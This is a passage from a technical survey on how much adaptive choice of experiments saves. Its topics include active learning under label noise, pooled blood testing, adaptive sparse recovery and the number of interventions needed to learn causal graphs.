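When ν is 5%, the active learner needs a twentieth as many labels as the passive learner at either accuracy, and both counts grow a hundredfold when ε falls from 1% to 0.1%. The proportional saving is largest when the best hypothesis is nearly right. When ν is 20%, the passive learner needs only five times as many labels as the active learner, and the constants omitted from the table could cancel much of that saving.

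The active count depends on ν and ε only through their ratio. It takes about 25d labels to get within 1 percentage point of a best-in-class error of 5%, or within 0.1 percentage points of a best-in-class error of 0.5%. The passive count rises from 500d in the first case to 5,000d in the second. At a fixed ε, a small best-in-class error makes passive learning easier too. *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime* (Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas, 2025) studies this regime in detail.

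Hanneke's method isolates the inputs where the labels are noisiest. *Optimal Learning under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses a similar strategy for passive learning. The learner looks for two hypotheses that both seem nearly as good as the best one but differ on a fairly large share of inputs. She sets aside the inputs on which they differ and repeats the search on the rest.

The part she sets aside stays small. The reason is easiest to see when the best hypothesis makes the likelier prediction at every input, although Hanneke's theorem does not require this. In that case, neither hypothesis in the pair can do better than the best one anywhere, and neither does much worse. Exactly one of the two is wrong on each input where they differ, so the best hypothesis must err on nearly half of those inputs. Since it errs on only a share ν of all inputs, the parts set aside cannot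 add up to much more than 2ν.

The learner now has two easier problems. Within the noisy part, an overall error of ε corresponds to an error of about ε/(2ν), so she needs on the order of d(ν/ε)² labels, which gives the leading term. Elsewhere, any two remaining hypotheses nearly agree, and she can compare them with far fewer labels. The older bounds applied the noisy part's higher label requirement to the whole region of disagreement, most of which might not be noisy.

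The smaller terms matter at moderate accuracy. The realizable case is a special case of the agnostic one, so the lower bound of min(s, 1/ε) labels, where s is the star number, still applies. Intervals have an infinite star number and a VC dimension of 2. At ε = 1% and ν = 5%, their leading term is 50 labels, but the search for a short interval can take on the order of 100. At ε = 0.1% with the same ν, the leading term is 5,000 labels and the search takes on the order of 1,000.

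### Massart and Tsybakov noise

The agnostic lower bound relies on labels that are close to coin tosses. Two standard conditions limit how common such labels can be. Both assume that the class contains a hypothesis that predicts the likelier label at every input, so all its errors come from randomness in the labels.

*Massart noise* means that the more likely result has a probability of at least ½ + γ at every input, for some fixed γ above zero. An alarm that is wrong one time in ten meets this condition with γ = 0.4.

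*Tsybakov noise* allows probabilities arbitrarily close to ½ but requires them to be rare. The share of inputs where the probability is within t of ½ is at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), where α lies between 0 and 1. If the alarm's probability of sounding rises through ½ in a straight line, this share is proportional to t, so α is ½. The condition approaches Massart noise as α approaches 1, and allows almost any amount of noise as α approaches 0.

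The next table shows how the number of labels grows as ε shrinks, ignoring logarithmic factors. The active column assumes that θ stays bounded.

| Noise | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Massart | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| Tsybakov | 1/ε^(2−α) | 1/ε^(2−2α) |
| Agnostic, ν fixed | 1/ε² | 1/ε², with a smaller constant |

For α = ½ and ε = 0.1%, passive learning needs about 32,000 experiments and active learning about 1,000, ignoring constant factors. With α = 1/κ, the two rates match those that Castro and Nowak found for a single threshold. The passive rate for general classes was known only up to a logarithmic factor for about twenty years, until Hanneke and colleagues proved that the factor is unnecessary.

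If θ is unbounded, the savings depend on how noisy the labels are. Under Massart noise, a class with an infinite star number can still require 1/ε labels, as it does without noise. But Hanneke and Yang proved that when α is at most ½, all classes of the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of labels in the worst case, which is fewer than passive learning needs. Noise alone then requires at least 1/ε labels, so searching for a rare exception adds little to the total.

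### Permission to abstain

When a result is almost a coin toss, finding the likelier outcome takes many tests but barely improves prediction. A learner who may answer "don't know" can skip those tests. *Chow's error* counts each such answer as ½ − γ of a mistake, slightly less than the half a mistake expected from a random guess. The learner's excess error is her Chow error minus the ordinary error of the best hypothesis, which must always make a prediction.

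Zhu illustrates the effect with a system that has only one input. Suppose abstaining counts as 0.4 of a mistake. About 740 tests are enough to estimate the probability of "sound" to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. If the estimate is more than 0.05 away from ½, the learner knows which result is more likely and predicts it. Otherwise, the true probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, so even the best prediction would be wrong at least 40% of the time, and abstaining is no worse. The learner's excess error is zero in both cases. Without abstention, reaching an excess error of 0.1% can take over a million tests.

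For general classes, Zhu gives a computationally efficient algorithm with an exponential saving in labels and no restriction on how noisy the results are. The algorithm stops asking about an input once it determines that the result there is close to a coin toss. A learner that always asks about the inputs it is least sure of would keep requesting labels for those inputs.

The guarantee requires that a version of the disagreement coefficient, adapted to functions that predict probabilities, stays small, and that the learner has a class of such functions containing the true one. The second condition assumes much more than the agnostic setting, which assumes nothing about the system. If someone has to act on every input, each "don't know" also has to become a guess, which can add up to γ more error than Chow's error allowed for.

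The assumption about probabilities can fail even when some function in the class leads to perfect decisions. A function that gives a result a 60% chance when the true chance is 90% still predicts the more likely result, but it will fit the data poorly. A learner that discards poorly fitting functions may then discard the one with the best predictions.

### Designing experiments around a wrong model

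A Bayesian experimenter assigns a probability to each hypothesis and chooses the experiment from which she expects to learn the most. She calculates this expectation from her model, so if the model is wrong, she may collect worse data than random sampling would give her.

Suppose an experimenter measures how a crop responds to fertilizer, at doses scaled from 0 to 1. She believes the response is a straight line but knows little else about it, and her measurement errors are normally distributed. The most informative design then puts half the measurements at dose 0 and half at dose 1. If the response really is a straight line, this design reaches the same average squared error as randomly chosen doses with a third fewer measurements.

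But suppose the response is the square of the dose. She finds a response of 0 at one end and 1 at the other, and draws a straight line between them. However many measurements she takes, her average squared error cannot fall below 1/30. Random doses lead to the line that fits best overall, which lies 1/6 below hers and has an average squared error of 1/180. Even if the standard deviation of one measurement is as large as the whole rise in the response, spreading the doses evenly gives a smaller total error once she takes about 25 measurements or more.

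She cannot detect the problem from her data, because every curve with the same end points predicts the same results. More measurements only make her more confident in the wrong line.

Active learners face the same danger when they concentrate their labels where the current hypothesis is uncertain. One remedy is *importance weighting*, in which the learner tests each example with some probability p and counts each label she gets 1/p times. An example that had a 10% chance of being tested counts ten times if she tests it. This makes the weighted error rates correct on average for the whole population, even if every hypothesis is wrong. But an occasional label with a very large weight can make the estimates unstable, so she can't let p get too small.

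If the experimenter in the fertilizer experiment moves a third of her measurements to dose ½, the error that remains with unlimited data falls from 1/30 to 1/80. She can also see from the middle measurements that the response is curved. If the response had been a straight line, she would have needed only 12.5% more measurements than with the original design.

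## Why does adaptivity gain little in pooled tests and sparse measurements?

When each test combines many unknowns, a plan fixed in advance can collect nearly as much information per test as an adaptive one. If an experimenter mixes hundreds of blood samples, or adds up thousands of unknown quantities with random weights, she can hardly predict the result, whatever the truth is. On the dial, by contrast, most settings fixed in advance turn out to lie far from the threshold, where the result was never in doubt. The simplest example of a fixed plan that works well is the binary-digit pools, which find one infected sample among 2^20 with 20 tests.

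### Pooled blood tests

The digit pools fail when several samples are infected, because one person's positive results hide another's. In 1943 Dorfman proposed a two-stage method in which the laboratory tests each pool once, then retests everyone in a positive pool individually. For k infected people among n, Aldridge and colleagues give the best pool size as √(n/k), which requires at most 2√(nk) tests. With 1,000 infected people in a million, each pool holds about 32 people, and the laboratory needs at most about 63,000 tests instead of a million.

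The counting bound is much lower. There are about 2^11,400 ways to choose 1,000 people from a million, so no method can reliably identify them with fewer than about 11,400 tests. For large populations the bound is close to k log2(n/k), which is about 10,000 in this example.

An adaptive experimenter can nearly reach the bound by repeated halving. She first splits the population into k groups of n/k people, which contain one infected person each on average. Starting with halves of the whole population would waste the first tests, because any half almost certainly contains an infected person. She tests each group and halves the positive ones until she finds an infected person, then tests the rest of that group. Finding one infected person in a group of n/k takes about log2(n/k) tests, or about 10 for a group of 1,000. The method never makes a mistake, and its total is k log2(n/k) tests plus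 a smaller term proportional to k.

A fixed plan has to rely on overlapping pools. Suppose the experimenter puts each person into 10 random pools of about 693 people, so that half of the pools test positive. This takes about 14,400 pools. Anyone in a negative pool is healthy. But about one healthy person in 1,000 is only in positive pools, which leaves 1,000 healthy people who cannot be told apart from the infected.

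Infected people can be hard to identify for the same reason. A person is *masked* if all 10 of their pools contain someone else who is infected, because the results would then be the same whether or not that person is infected. With 10 pools each, about one of the 1,000 infected people is masked and can't be distinguished from the 1,000 masked healthy people. With fewer pools each, several infected people would be masked. Each person therefore has to be in at least about log2 k pools, which requires k log2 k / ln 2 tests.

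In *Optimal Group Testing* (2019), Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard and colleagues proved that no fixed plan avoids this problem. When n is large and a small chance of error is acceptable, the number of tests a fixed plan needs is the larger of k log2(n/k) and k log2 k / ln 2. They also constructed a plan that achieves this number and an efficient method for interpreting its results, though Aldridge and colleagues know of no one who has tried it.

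The table applies these formulas to a million people. The last two columns leave out smaller terms.

| Infected people | Dorfman's method, at most | Best fixed plan | Best adaptive plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 63,000 | 14,400 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 192,000 | 66,000 |

Coja-Oghlan and colleagues write k as n^θ, so the rows correspond to θ = 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Up to θ ≈ 0.41, or roughly 290 infected people in a million, adaptivity does not reduce the number of tests to leading order. Above that, a fixed plan needs θ/((1 − θ) ln 2) times as many tests as an adaptive one, which is 1.44 times as many at θ = 1/2 and 2.9 times at θ = 2/3. The ratio is constant for any given θ but grows without limit as θ approaches 1.

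Coja-Oghlan and colleagues prove that a second stage is enough to close this gap and reach the counting bound at every θ below 1. The first stage classifies nearly everyone correctly, and the second corrects the few mistakes.

If those mistakes are acceptable, a fixed plan doesn't need the second stage. In *Optimal Non-Adaptive Group Testing with One-Sided Error Guarantees*, McMorrow and Scarlett (2025) explain that a fixed plan meets the counting bound at every θ if it may misclassify a small share of people, both infected and healthy. They prove that it still meets the bound if the only mistakes allowed are missed infections. If it has to catch every infected person and may only misclassify a few healthy people as infected, as in containing a dangerous disease, it needs up to 44% more tests.

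Pooling stops helping when infection is common. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues cite a proof by Aldridge that if a constant share of the population is infected, however small, no testing plan set in advance improves on individual tests. Ungar proved that even adaptive pooling doesn't improve on them once the share reaches about 38%.

### When every case must succeed

The fixed plans above can fail for a few combinations of infected people. A fixed plan that rules out all such failures needs far more tests.

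Suppose the experimenter knows only that at most 1,000 people are infected. If someone is in 999 pools and each contains another person who is infected, all 999 pools test positive whether or not the first person is infected. To be certain of the answer, a fixed plan must therefore put each person in at least 1,000 pools or test that person alone, whereas the random plan used only 10 pools per person. In general, a fixed plan that guarantees the right answer needs on the order of k² tests, or n if that is smaller. With 1,000 infected people in a million, k² equals n, so pooling in a fixed plan saves at most a constant factor. Adaptive halving gives the same certainty with little more than 10,000 tests.

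The difference comes entirely from rare combinations. McMorrow and Scarlett note that even a plan that must work in every case needs only on the order of k log n tests if it may misclassify a few people.

### Noisy pools and threshold tests

If one pool result in ten is wrong, each result carries at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum number of tests needed to find 1,000 infected people in a million rises from 10,000 to about 18,800. According to Aldridge and colleagues, random pools fixed in advance reach this kind of minimum, to leading order, when the number of infected people stays fixed as the population grows.

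For larger numbers of infected people, *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (Scarlett, 2018) gives a two-stage method. The first stage finds nearly all the infected people with about 18,800 pools. The second looks for those the first missed and tests each of the 1,000 suspects individually about 14 times, which adds some 13,500 tests.

Some of these extra tests are unavoidable. Scarlett proves that even adaptive methods need on the order of k log k noisy tests. A pool can confirm that someone is infected only if nobody else in it is, so each infected person needs separate confirmation. The method uses far fewer tests than the best guarantees for fixed plans at the time, particularly when errors are rare. But the best possible fixed plan is unknown for many combinations of error rate and prevalence, so it is unclear how many tests adaptivity saves with noisy pools.

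Changing the test can save about as much as adding a stage. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing* (van der Hofstad, Müller and Riddlesden, 2026) studies tests that are positive only if a pool contains at least t infected people. Random fixed plans need as many of these threshold tests as ordinary tests at low prevalence, but fewer at higher prevalence. With 1,000 infected people in a million and t = 2, the paper's formula gives about 10,900 threshold tests, compared with 14,400 ordinary tests and the counting bound of 10,000.

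The saving comes from less masking. With t = 2, a person's status affects the test result only if exactly one other person in the pool is infected. A person's status affects the result in 29% of the pools in the best design, compared with half in an ordinary one. But the pools are much larger, so each person is in about twice as many of them, and fewer people end up masked. The finding covers plans that put everyone in the same number of random pools. For t above 2, the proof that the plan succeeds depends on an unproved conjecture. When a fixed share of the population is infected, threshold tests appear to be harder to use than ordinary ones.

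### Finding a few large values among many

Suppose 100 of 10,000 plots of land are contaminated, and an instrument can measure any weighted sum of the contamination levels. In general, n unknown numbers form a list x, of which at most k are not zero. Measurement i returns

y_i = a_i1 x_1 + a_i2 x_2 + … + a_in x_n + error,

where the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The squares of the weights in each measurement may add up to at most 1. Without this limit on measurement power, the experimenter could make the errors irrelevant by using enormous weights.

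Researchers in *compressed sensing* usually choose the weights at random in advance, so nearly all the power falls on clean plots. An adaptive experimenter might hope to find the contaminated plots with half of her m measurements and use the other half on those plots alone. If the first half succeeded, her average squared error per plot would be 2(k/n)(k/m)σ². Every fixed plan has a worst-case error of at least a constant times (k/m) log(n/k) σ². With 100 contaminated plots out of 10,000, she would therefore reduce the error by a factor of 50 and also remove the logarithm.

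Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing*, prove that no adaptive strategy can guarantee this. For large k, the worst-case average squared error of any strategy is at least

(1/7)(k/m)σ².

Adaptivity can therefore remove the factor log(n/k), but it cannot provide the much larger factor of n/k.

Their proof uses contamination that is just too weak to find. Suppose the experimenter has 10,000 measurements, enough to measure every plot once, and each contaminated plot has a level of 1.33σ. If she measures every plot once, about 900 clean plots will read above 1.33σ by chance, along with about 50 contaminated ones, and she will have no measurements left to recheck them. The theorem also covers every other way of dividing the budget, including measuring sums over many plots, and by the time she knows where to measure, she has too few measurements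 left to benefit.

Adaptivity does help when contamination is strong. If the level is 10σ and she has 20,000 measurements, one reading of each plot almost certainly reveals the 100 contaminated ones. She can then take 100 more readings of each contaminated plot, which reduces the standard deviation of her estimate to 0.1σ. Measuring every plot twice would leave it at 0.71σ, so adaptivity reduces the squared error by a factor of 50, as hoped.

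Adaptivity also helps find signals of intermediate strength. Suppose the experimenter can take an average of one reading per place. The largest error is typically about 5σ among a million empty places and about 6σ among a billion, so with a fixed plan, signals must be stronger when there are more places. An adaptive experimenter can take a rough reading everywhere and drop the places that read below zero. This removes half of the empty places but few of those with signals, and she can repeat it with more precise readings of the places that remain. *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (Castro, 2014) shows that the strength needed to find all s signals adaptively is about √(2 ln s) × σ, however many empty places there are. For 100 signals, this is 3σ.

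### From log n to log log n

Indyk, Price and Woodruff (2011), in *On the Power of Adaptivity in Sparse Recovery*, use a different measure of error. Their list of n numbers may contain a few large ones and many small ones. The experimenter's error may exceed that of the best description that keeps only k numbers by at most a fixed proportion, such as 10%. Fixed plans need on the order of k log(n/k) measurements, while their adaptive method needs only on the order of k log log(n/k).

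Their method builds on the fact that two measurements can locate a number if every other number in the list is zero. The first measurement adds up the whole list, and the second multiplies each number by its position before adding. If the sums are 3 and 2,100, the number is at position 2,100/3 = 700. Small numbers elsewhere in the list disturb this ratio, which may be too inaccurate to locate one position among n but accurate enough to locate one block among a few. Once the experimenter restricts her measurements to that block, most of the small numbers no longer affect them, and the ratio becomes accurate enough to distinguish many more blocks in the next round. The number of binary digits of the position that she learns grows by about half in each round, so squaring the length of the list, which doubles the number of digits, adds only about two rounds.

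For a single large number, this is an exponential saving over fixed plans. With 1,000 large numbers among 1,000 × 2^20, the formulas give 20,000 measurements for a fixed plan and about 4,300 for the adaptive one, ignoring constant factors. Adaptivity can remove most of the logarithm, but the factor k remains, as the theorem of Arias-Castro and colleagues requires. The results are consistent because the two settings are essentially equivalent, according to Price and Woodruff (2012) in *Lower Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery*.

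Price and Woodruff also prove that finding even a single large number in a list of n requires on the order of log log n measurements. An experimenter who does not know where the number is has to spread her measurement power over the whole list, so one measurement gives her only a constant number of bits. The more she knows about the number's position, the more she can concentrate that power. But if she has b bits of information, the next measurement can add at most a constant times b + 1. Her information can therefore grow at most exponentially with the number of measurements, and she needs log2 n bits to locate the number.

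If the experimenter must take the measurements in R rounds, she needs on the order of R × (log n)^(1/R) of them. Existing methods achieve this when the number of large values and the accuracy are fixed. When log2 n is 64, the formula gives 64 measurements for one round, 16 for two and 12 for three. Most of the reduction comes from adding the second round, as with pooled tests.

Some instruments cannot concentrate their measurements in this way. A Fourier measurement, for example, gives every position a weight of the same size. Price and Woodruff cite a proof that adaptive methods limited to Fourier measurements still need on the order of k log(n/k) / log log n of them.

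### A factor of two for linear problems

Numerical analysts have proved a much more general theorem. Suppose a surveyor wants to find the height of a road along its whole length and knows only that the slope never exceeds a certain limit. The set of possible height profiles is *convex*, because any weighted average of two possible profiles is also possible. It is also *symmetric*, because turning a possible profile upside down gives another possible profile. Heights are *linear* measurements, because if one profile is the sum of two others, its height at each point is the sum of their heights there.

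Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, state the theorem for all problems of this kind. If the measurements and the quantity sought are both linear and the method uses no randomness, adaptive choice reduces the worst-case error by at most a factor of two. In many cases it does not reduce the error at all. The proof turns any adaptive method into a fixed plan:

1. Suppose every measurement gives zero. Write down the measurements that the adaptive method would make, and use these as the fixed plan.
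2. If two profiles f and g give the same results under this plan, then h = (f − g)/2 gives zero every time, and so does −h. Both are possible profiles, because the set is convex and symmetric.
3. The adaptive method gets only zeros from both h and −h, so it has to give the same answer for both. For at least one of them, its error is at least the size of h.
4. The profiles f and g differ by twice the size of h. A surveyor who uses the fixed plan and picks any profile that fits her results therefore has at most twice the worst-case error of the adaptive method.

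A surveyor whose readings are all zero has the same problem as someone searching for the hidden interval. A bump could lie between any two readings, and the surveyor can't use them to tell where to measure next.

Krieg and Ullrich report a similar result for optimization. For a convex, symmetric class of functions, any adaptive method of estimating a function's minimum value has at least half the worst-case error of the best fixed plan for approximating the whole function. Adaptive optimizers often do much better in practice, which Krieg and Ullrich take to mean that such a class is a poor model of the functions people meet.

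The theorem does not apply to binary search on the dial, because the position of a threshold is not a linear function of the system. It also does not apply to functions that can only rise, because this class is not symmetric: a rising function turned upside down falls. This lack of symmetry alone can make adaptivity useful. Suppose the experimenter wants to approximate a whole rising function that can rise by at most √r over a distance r. Ignoring constants, an error of 1% takes 10,000 evaluations with a fixed plan and about 1,300 with an adaptive one, which can place more evaluations where the function is steep.

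### What randomness changes

The proof of the factor of two fails if the experimenter chooses her measurements at random. No single function is certain to give zero in all the measurements she has not yet drawn, so she can use earlier results to decide where to measure next. For a long time nobody knew whether adaptivity could then reduce the number of measurements by more than a constant factor.

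*Randomized Complexity of Parametric Integration and the Role of Adaption I* (Heinrich, 2023) settled the question by studying how to estimate the averages of many rows of numbers from samples. With n samples, the error of the best fixed random plan can be about n^(1/8) times that of the best adaptive one, ignoring logarithms, which is about 3 times for 10,000 samples. Heinrich found larger factors for other problems, about n^(1/2) in *Randomized Complexity of Vector-Valued Approximation* (2023) and, for a problem whose answer is a single number, about n^(1/4) in *Randomized Complexity of Mean Computation and the Adaption Problem* (2024).

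The largest known gap between adaptive and fixed plans comes from estimating every entry of a long list from random weighted sums. *Uniform approximation of vectors using adaptive randomized information* (2024) considers lists whose length grows exponentially with the number of measurements n. The error of every fixed random plan stays above 1/100, while the adaptive error falls roughly as 1/n.

*On the power of adaption and randomization* (Krieg, Novak and Ullrich, 2024) proves that the gap cannot be much larger. For linear problems on convex, symmetric classes, adaptivity and randomness together improve the error's rate of convergence by at most a factor of n, again ignoring logarithms. If the experimenter measures the error by a sum of squares, the limit is √n. For convex classes that are not symmetric, the best proven limit is n^(3/2), but Krieg and Ullrich know of no example with a gain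 larger than n.

All these limits assume linear measurements. Krieg and Ullrich consider an experimenter who can measure any quantity that varies continuously with the unknown. A fixed plan then still needs m measurements to determine m numbers to a given accuracy, but an adaptive plan needs only about log2(m + 1) + 1, which is 21 for a million numbers.

The method divides the space of possible answers into small regions and colours them with m + 1 colours, so that regions of the same colour never touch. If the answer consists of two numbers, this is a map of the plane in three colours. The experimenter finds the colour of the true region with a binary search, measuring the distance to groups of colours. A last measurement gives a different reading in every region of that colour and so identifies the true one. Because this reading distinguishes infinitely many regions, it must be exact, and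 even very small errors destroy most of the saving. Krieg and Ullrich therefore consider such measurements too powerful to be realistic.

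## How many interventions does it take to learn what causes what?

Experiments on cause and effect resemble pooled tests. A plan fixed in advance can work well when an experimenter can set many variables at once, but choosing each experiment based on earlier results often helps a lot when only one variable can be set at a time.

A *causal graph* has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it affects directly. The hypothesis class is the set of such graphs without loops. In an *intervention*, the experimenter sets one or more variables to values she picks at random. This removes every arrow into those variables and leaves the others unchanged.

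Three variables allow 25 different graphs. Suppose exercise and mood are correlated, but not among people who sleep equally well. Three graphs predict this pattern:

- exercise → sleep → mood
- exercise ← sleep ← mood
- exercise ← sleep → mood

Further observation cannot tell them apart, so they form a *Markov equivalence class*. The graph exercise → sleep ← mood predicts the opposite pattern, with exercise and mood unrelated overall but related among people who sleep equally well. In general, two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and contain the same common effects of unlinked causes (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2012, *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data*). The 25 graphs form 11 classes.

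Randomizing sleep distinguishes the three graphs, because only mood responds under the first, only exercise under the second, and both under the third. Randomizing exercise may not be enough, because sleep responds only under the first graph, and if it doesn't respond, the other two remain possible.

### Counting in the worst case

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2005, reissued 2012) gives the number of experiments that are enough to identify any causal graph on n variables. It assumes that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and that variables are independent only where the graph implies it.

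In the worst case, every pair of variables is linked, and observation reveals none of the directions. An experiment shows the direction of the link between two variables only if it randomizes exactly one of them. Randomizing both breaks the link whichever way it runs, and randomizing neither shows only that the link exists.

An experimenter who can randomize only one variable at a time needs n − 1 interventions in the worst case to learn the causal order of n variables. If she leaves two variables untouched and they are neighbours in the causal order, her results will be the same whichever one causes the other. Choosing each intervention based on earlier results does not lower this bound, because each variable she randomizes may turn out to be an effect of all those she has not yet tried, which tells her nothing about their order.

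If she can set any number of variables at once, the binary-digit method used for blood samples reduces the count to a logarithm. She numbers 16 variables from 0 to 15 and, for each of the four digits, randomizes the variables that have a 1 in that place:

1. 8 to 15
2. 4 to 7 and 12 to 15
3. 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14 and 15
4. all the odd numbers

Each variable gets a different binary number, and each experiment randomizes the variables with a 1 in a particular digit. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomizes one variable of the pair and not the other. For example, variables 5 (0101) and 7 (0111) differ only in the third digit, so the third experiment randomizes 7 but not 5. If 7 directly affects 5, that experiment shows it. Otherwise, any direct link between them must run from 5 to 7.

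Variable 15 (1111) is randomized in all four experiments, so they never reveal arrows into it. A round of passive observation reveals which variables are linked to it. Counting that round, 16 variables take five experiments, compared with 15 when setting one variable at a time. With 15 variables, no variable needs the label 1111, so four experiments are enough without the observation. Eberhardt and colleagues prove that the minimum is log2 n, rounded down, plus 1. For 2^20 variables, that is 21 experiments instead of 1,048,575, though 20 of them each set about half a million variables.

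Sets of variables that split up every pair in this way are called a *separating system*.

### What observation saves

Observation usually reveals the direction of some arrows. It shows which variables are linked and which are common effects of unlinked causes. The directions of more arrows follow by elimination, because reversing them would create a loop or another common effect of unlinked causes, which the data would have shown.

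The experimenter only has to separate pairs of variables whose link is still undirected. She can therefore colour the variables so that each such pair gets two different colours, and number the colours instead of the variables. *Experimental Design for Cost-Aware Learning of Causal Graphs* (2018) gives the minimum number of interventions in a fixed plan as log2 of the fewest colours needed, rounded up.

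The undirected parts that observation leaves need as many colours as there are variables in their largest *clique*, a group in which every pair is linked. Hauser and Bühlmann prove that log2 of this number, rounded up, is enough interventions to find every direction, and that in the worst case no fewer will do. If the largest clique among the 16 variables has four members, two interventions are enough. If the undirected links form a tree, two colours are enough, and she can find every direction by randomizing all the variables of one colour at once.

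### When only a few variables can be set at once

The digit method randomizes up to half of the variables, which is often impractical. In biology, for example, it may require complicated changes to many genes. *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* (Shanmugam, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2015) studies experiments that set at most k variables. It replaces binary digits with a larger alphabet, so that fewer variables share each letter.

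Suppose an experimenter has 1,024 variables, all linked to each other, and can set at most 32 at a time. She gives each variable a different two-letter label from an alphabet of 32 letters. For each position and each letter of the alphabet except the first, she randomizes the 32 variables with that letter in that position. This takes 2 × 31 = 62 interventions, compared with 10 if she could set any number at once and 1,023 if she could set only one. No separating system with this size limit has fewer than 50 interventions. Eberhardt and colleagues gave 111 experiments as the worst-case minimum, but this was too high, since the 62 interventions and a round of observation are enough.

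### How much adaptive choice helps

If every pair of variables is linked, adaptivity alone does not reduce the worst-case number of interventions, whatever their size. Shanmugam and colleagues prove that any adaptive method without randomness may have to perform every intervention in a separating system.

Combining adaptivity with random choice reduces the number of interventions from about log n to about log log n. Suppose an experimenter randomizes a random half of 2^20 variables, which are all linked to each other. The direction of the link between two variables in the same half remains unknown only if no variable from the other half lies between them in the causal order. The undecided variables therefore form runs, like runs of heads or tails in a million coin tosses, and the chance that any run is longer than 32 is about one in 8,000. If none is, she can number the variables within each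 run and apply the digit method to all the runs at once. This takes five more interventions, for a total of six instead of 20.

This trick is less useful if she can set only k variables at a time. She must randomize at least one of every two neighbours in the causal order, and so at least half of all n variables. That takes at least n/(2k) interventions, however she chooses them.

When causal links are sparse and an experimenter can set only one variable at a time, choosing each intervention based on earlier results can save exponentially many interventions. Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya (2022), in *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs*, measure this by comparing *search*, where the experimenter has to find the graph, with *verification*, where she only has to check a graph that an expert has proposed.

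Suppose observation shows that 1,023 variables are linked in a line and that none is a common effect of its neighbours. One variable must then be the source, with all arrows pointing away from it. If an expert names the source, randomizing that variable is enough to check the claim. Without an expert, an experimenter can randomize the middle variable and see which of its neighbours respond. This shows whether the source is to the left, to the right, or the middle variable itself, so binary search finds it in at most nine interventions. An experimenter who fixes the plan in advance must randomize at least one end of every link, which takes 511 interventions.

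| 1,023 variables, set one at a time | Verification | Adaptive search | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked in a line | 1 | 9 | 511 |
| Every pair linked | 511 | 1,022 | 1,022 |

To verify a graph, she only has to test its *covered edges*, which are arrows whose two ends have the same direct causes, not counting the arrow itself. Reversing one of these gives an equivalent graph, so observation cannot confirm its direction. Choo and colleagues prove that once these directions are known, all the others follow. In the line, only the two arrows leaving the source are covered, so randomizing the source tests them both. When every pair is linked, the covered edges join consecutive variables in the causal order, so she has to randomize every second variable.

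They also give a search method that needs at most about 2 log2 n times as many interventions as verification. In each undirected part of the graph, it picks a clique whose removal leaves pieces of at most half the size, randomizes the clique's members one by one, and repeats this on the pieces. The line example shows that no method can avoid the logarithmic factor in general.

The guarantee fails if the experimenter cares about only some of the arrows. *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (2023) describes graphs in which one intervention verifies the directions of the chosen arrows, but finding those directions can require as many interventions as it takes to cover at least one end of every chosen arrow. If she wants all the arrows within some group of variables, the gap between verifying and finding is again only logarithmic, this time in the size of the group.

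### Samples per intervention

All these counts assume that a single experiment reveals an intervention's effects without error. In practice, the experimenter has to repeat each intervention because the results vary by chance. Suppose one variable affects another with strength 0.15, the experimenter can set the first to 2, and the second varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1. The intervention then shifts the second variable by 0.3 on average. By the change-of-measure bound, distinguishing this shift from no effect with a 5% chance of error takes at least 59 samples on average. If the strength is 0.015, it takes at least about 5,900.

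Choosing interventions carefully may not help if each one has few samples. In Hauser and Bühlmann's simulations with 30 variables, carefully chosen interventions did no better than random ones with 50 samples per intervention, but did noticeably better with 5,000.

Elahi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Online Experimental Design for Causal Discovery*, bound the number of interventional samples needed for general graphs, but assume that the experimenter has unlimited observational data. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *FOCUS*, drop that assumption for systems with linear effects and normally distributed noise. Their experimenter starts with no data and must find both the graph and the strength of each arrow. At each step she either observes or randomizes one variable.

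The minimum has the same form as Chernoff's, with interventions in place of assays. An experimenter loses nothing by using only the highest and lowest permitted settings of each variable, which leaves 13 possible experiments for six variables. Xu and Zhang's method comes within a constant factor of the minimum as δ shrinks, but the factor depends on the system. In simulations with six variables, it did slightly worse than random choice at first but soon did better. The graph was often right well before the strengths were accurate.

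Some systems need few samples per intervention. *Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) considers chain reactions, in which blocking one component stops everything downstream of it. The only mistake is to count a component as downstream because it happened not to start in any run. If every component that is not downstream starts with probability at least q, n runs for each blocked component give a total error probability of at most N(N − 1)e^(−qn) for N components. With q = 0.5 and a 5% chance of error, 25 runs per blocked component are enough for 100 components, and 34 are enough for 1,000.

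### Hidden common causes and feedback

If two variables have a hidden common cause, they can be correlated without either affecting the other. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, prove that such hidden causes can remove the logarithmic saving from setting many variables at once. Their lower bounds, which allow for feedback loops, apply to an experimenter who relies on testing which variables are independent.

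In the worst case, every pair of variables has a hidden common cause. Finding all the direct causes of one variable then requires an experiment that randomizes all of those causes but not the variable itself. If each variable affects all later ones, no single experiment can do this for two variables. Sixteen variables can therefore require 16 experiments, compared with five when there are no hidden common causes.

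Locating the hidden causes can take even more experiments. To test whether two unlinked variables share a hidden cause, the experimenter has to randomize all their direct causes without intervening on either variable. Suppose the 16 variables form two groups of eight, with an arrow between every pair within a group and none between the groups. Each of the 64 pairs across the groups then needs its own experiment. For n variables, the worst case is about n²/4 experiments.

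*Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) finds that when each experiment sets one of n variables, hidden variables and selective sampling raise the worst-case number of experiments only from n − 1 to n. However, the recovered graph must be less detailed, because finding every direct arrow can require setting many variables at once.

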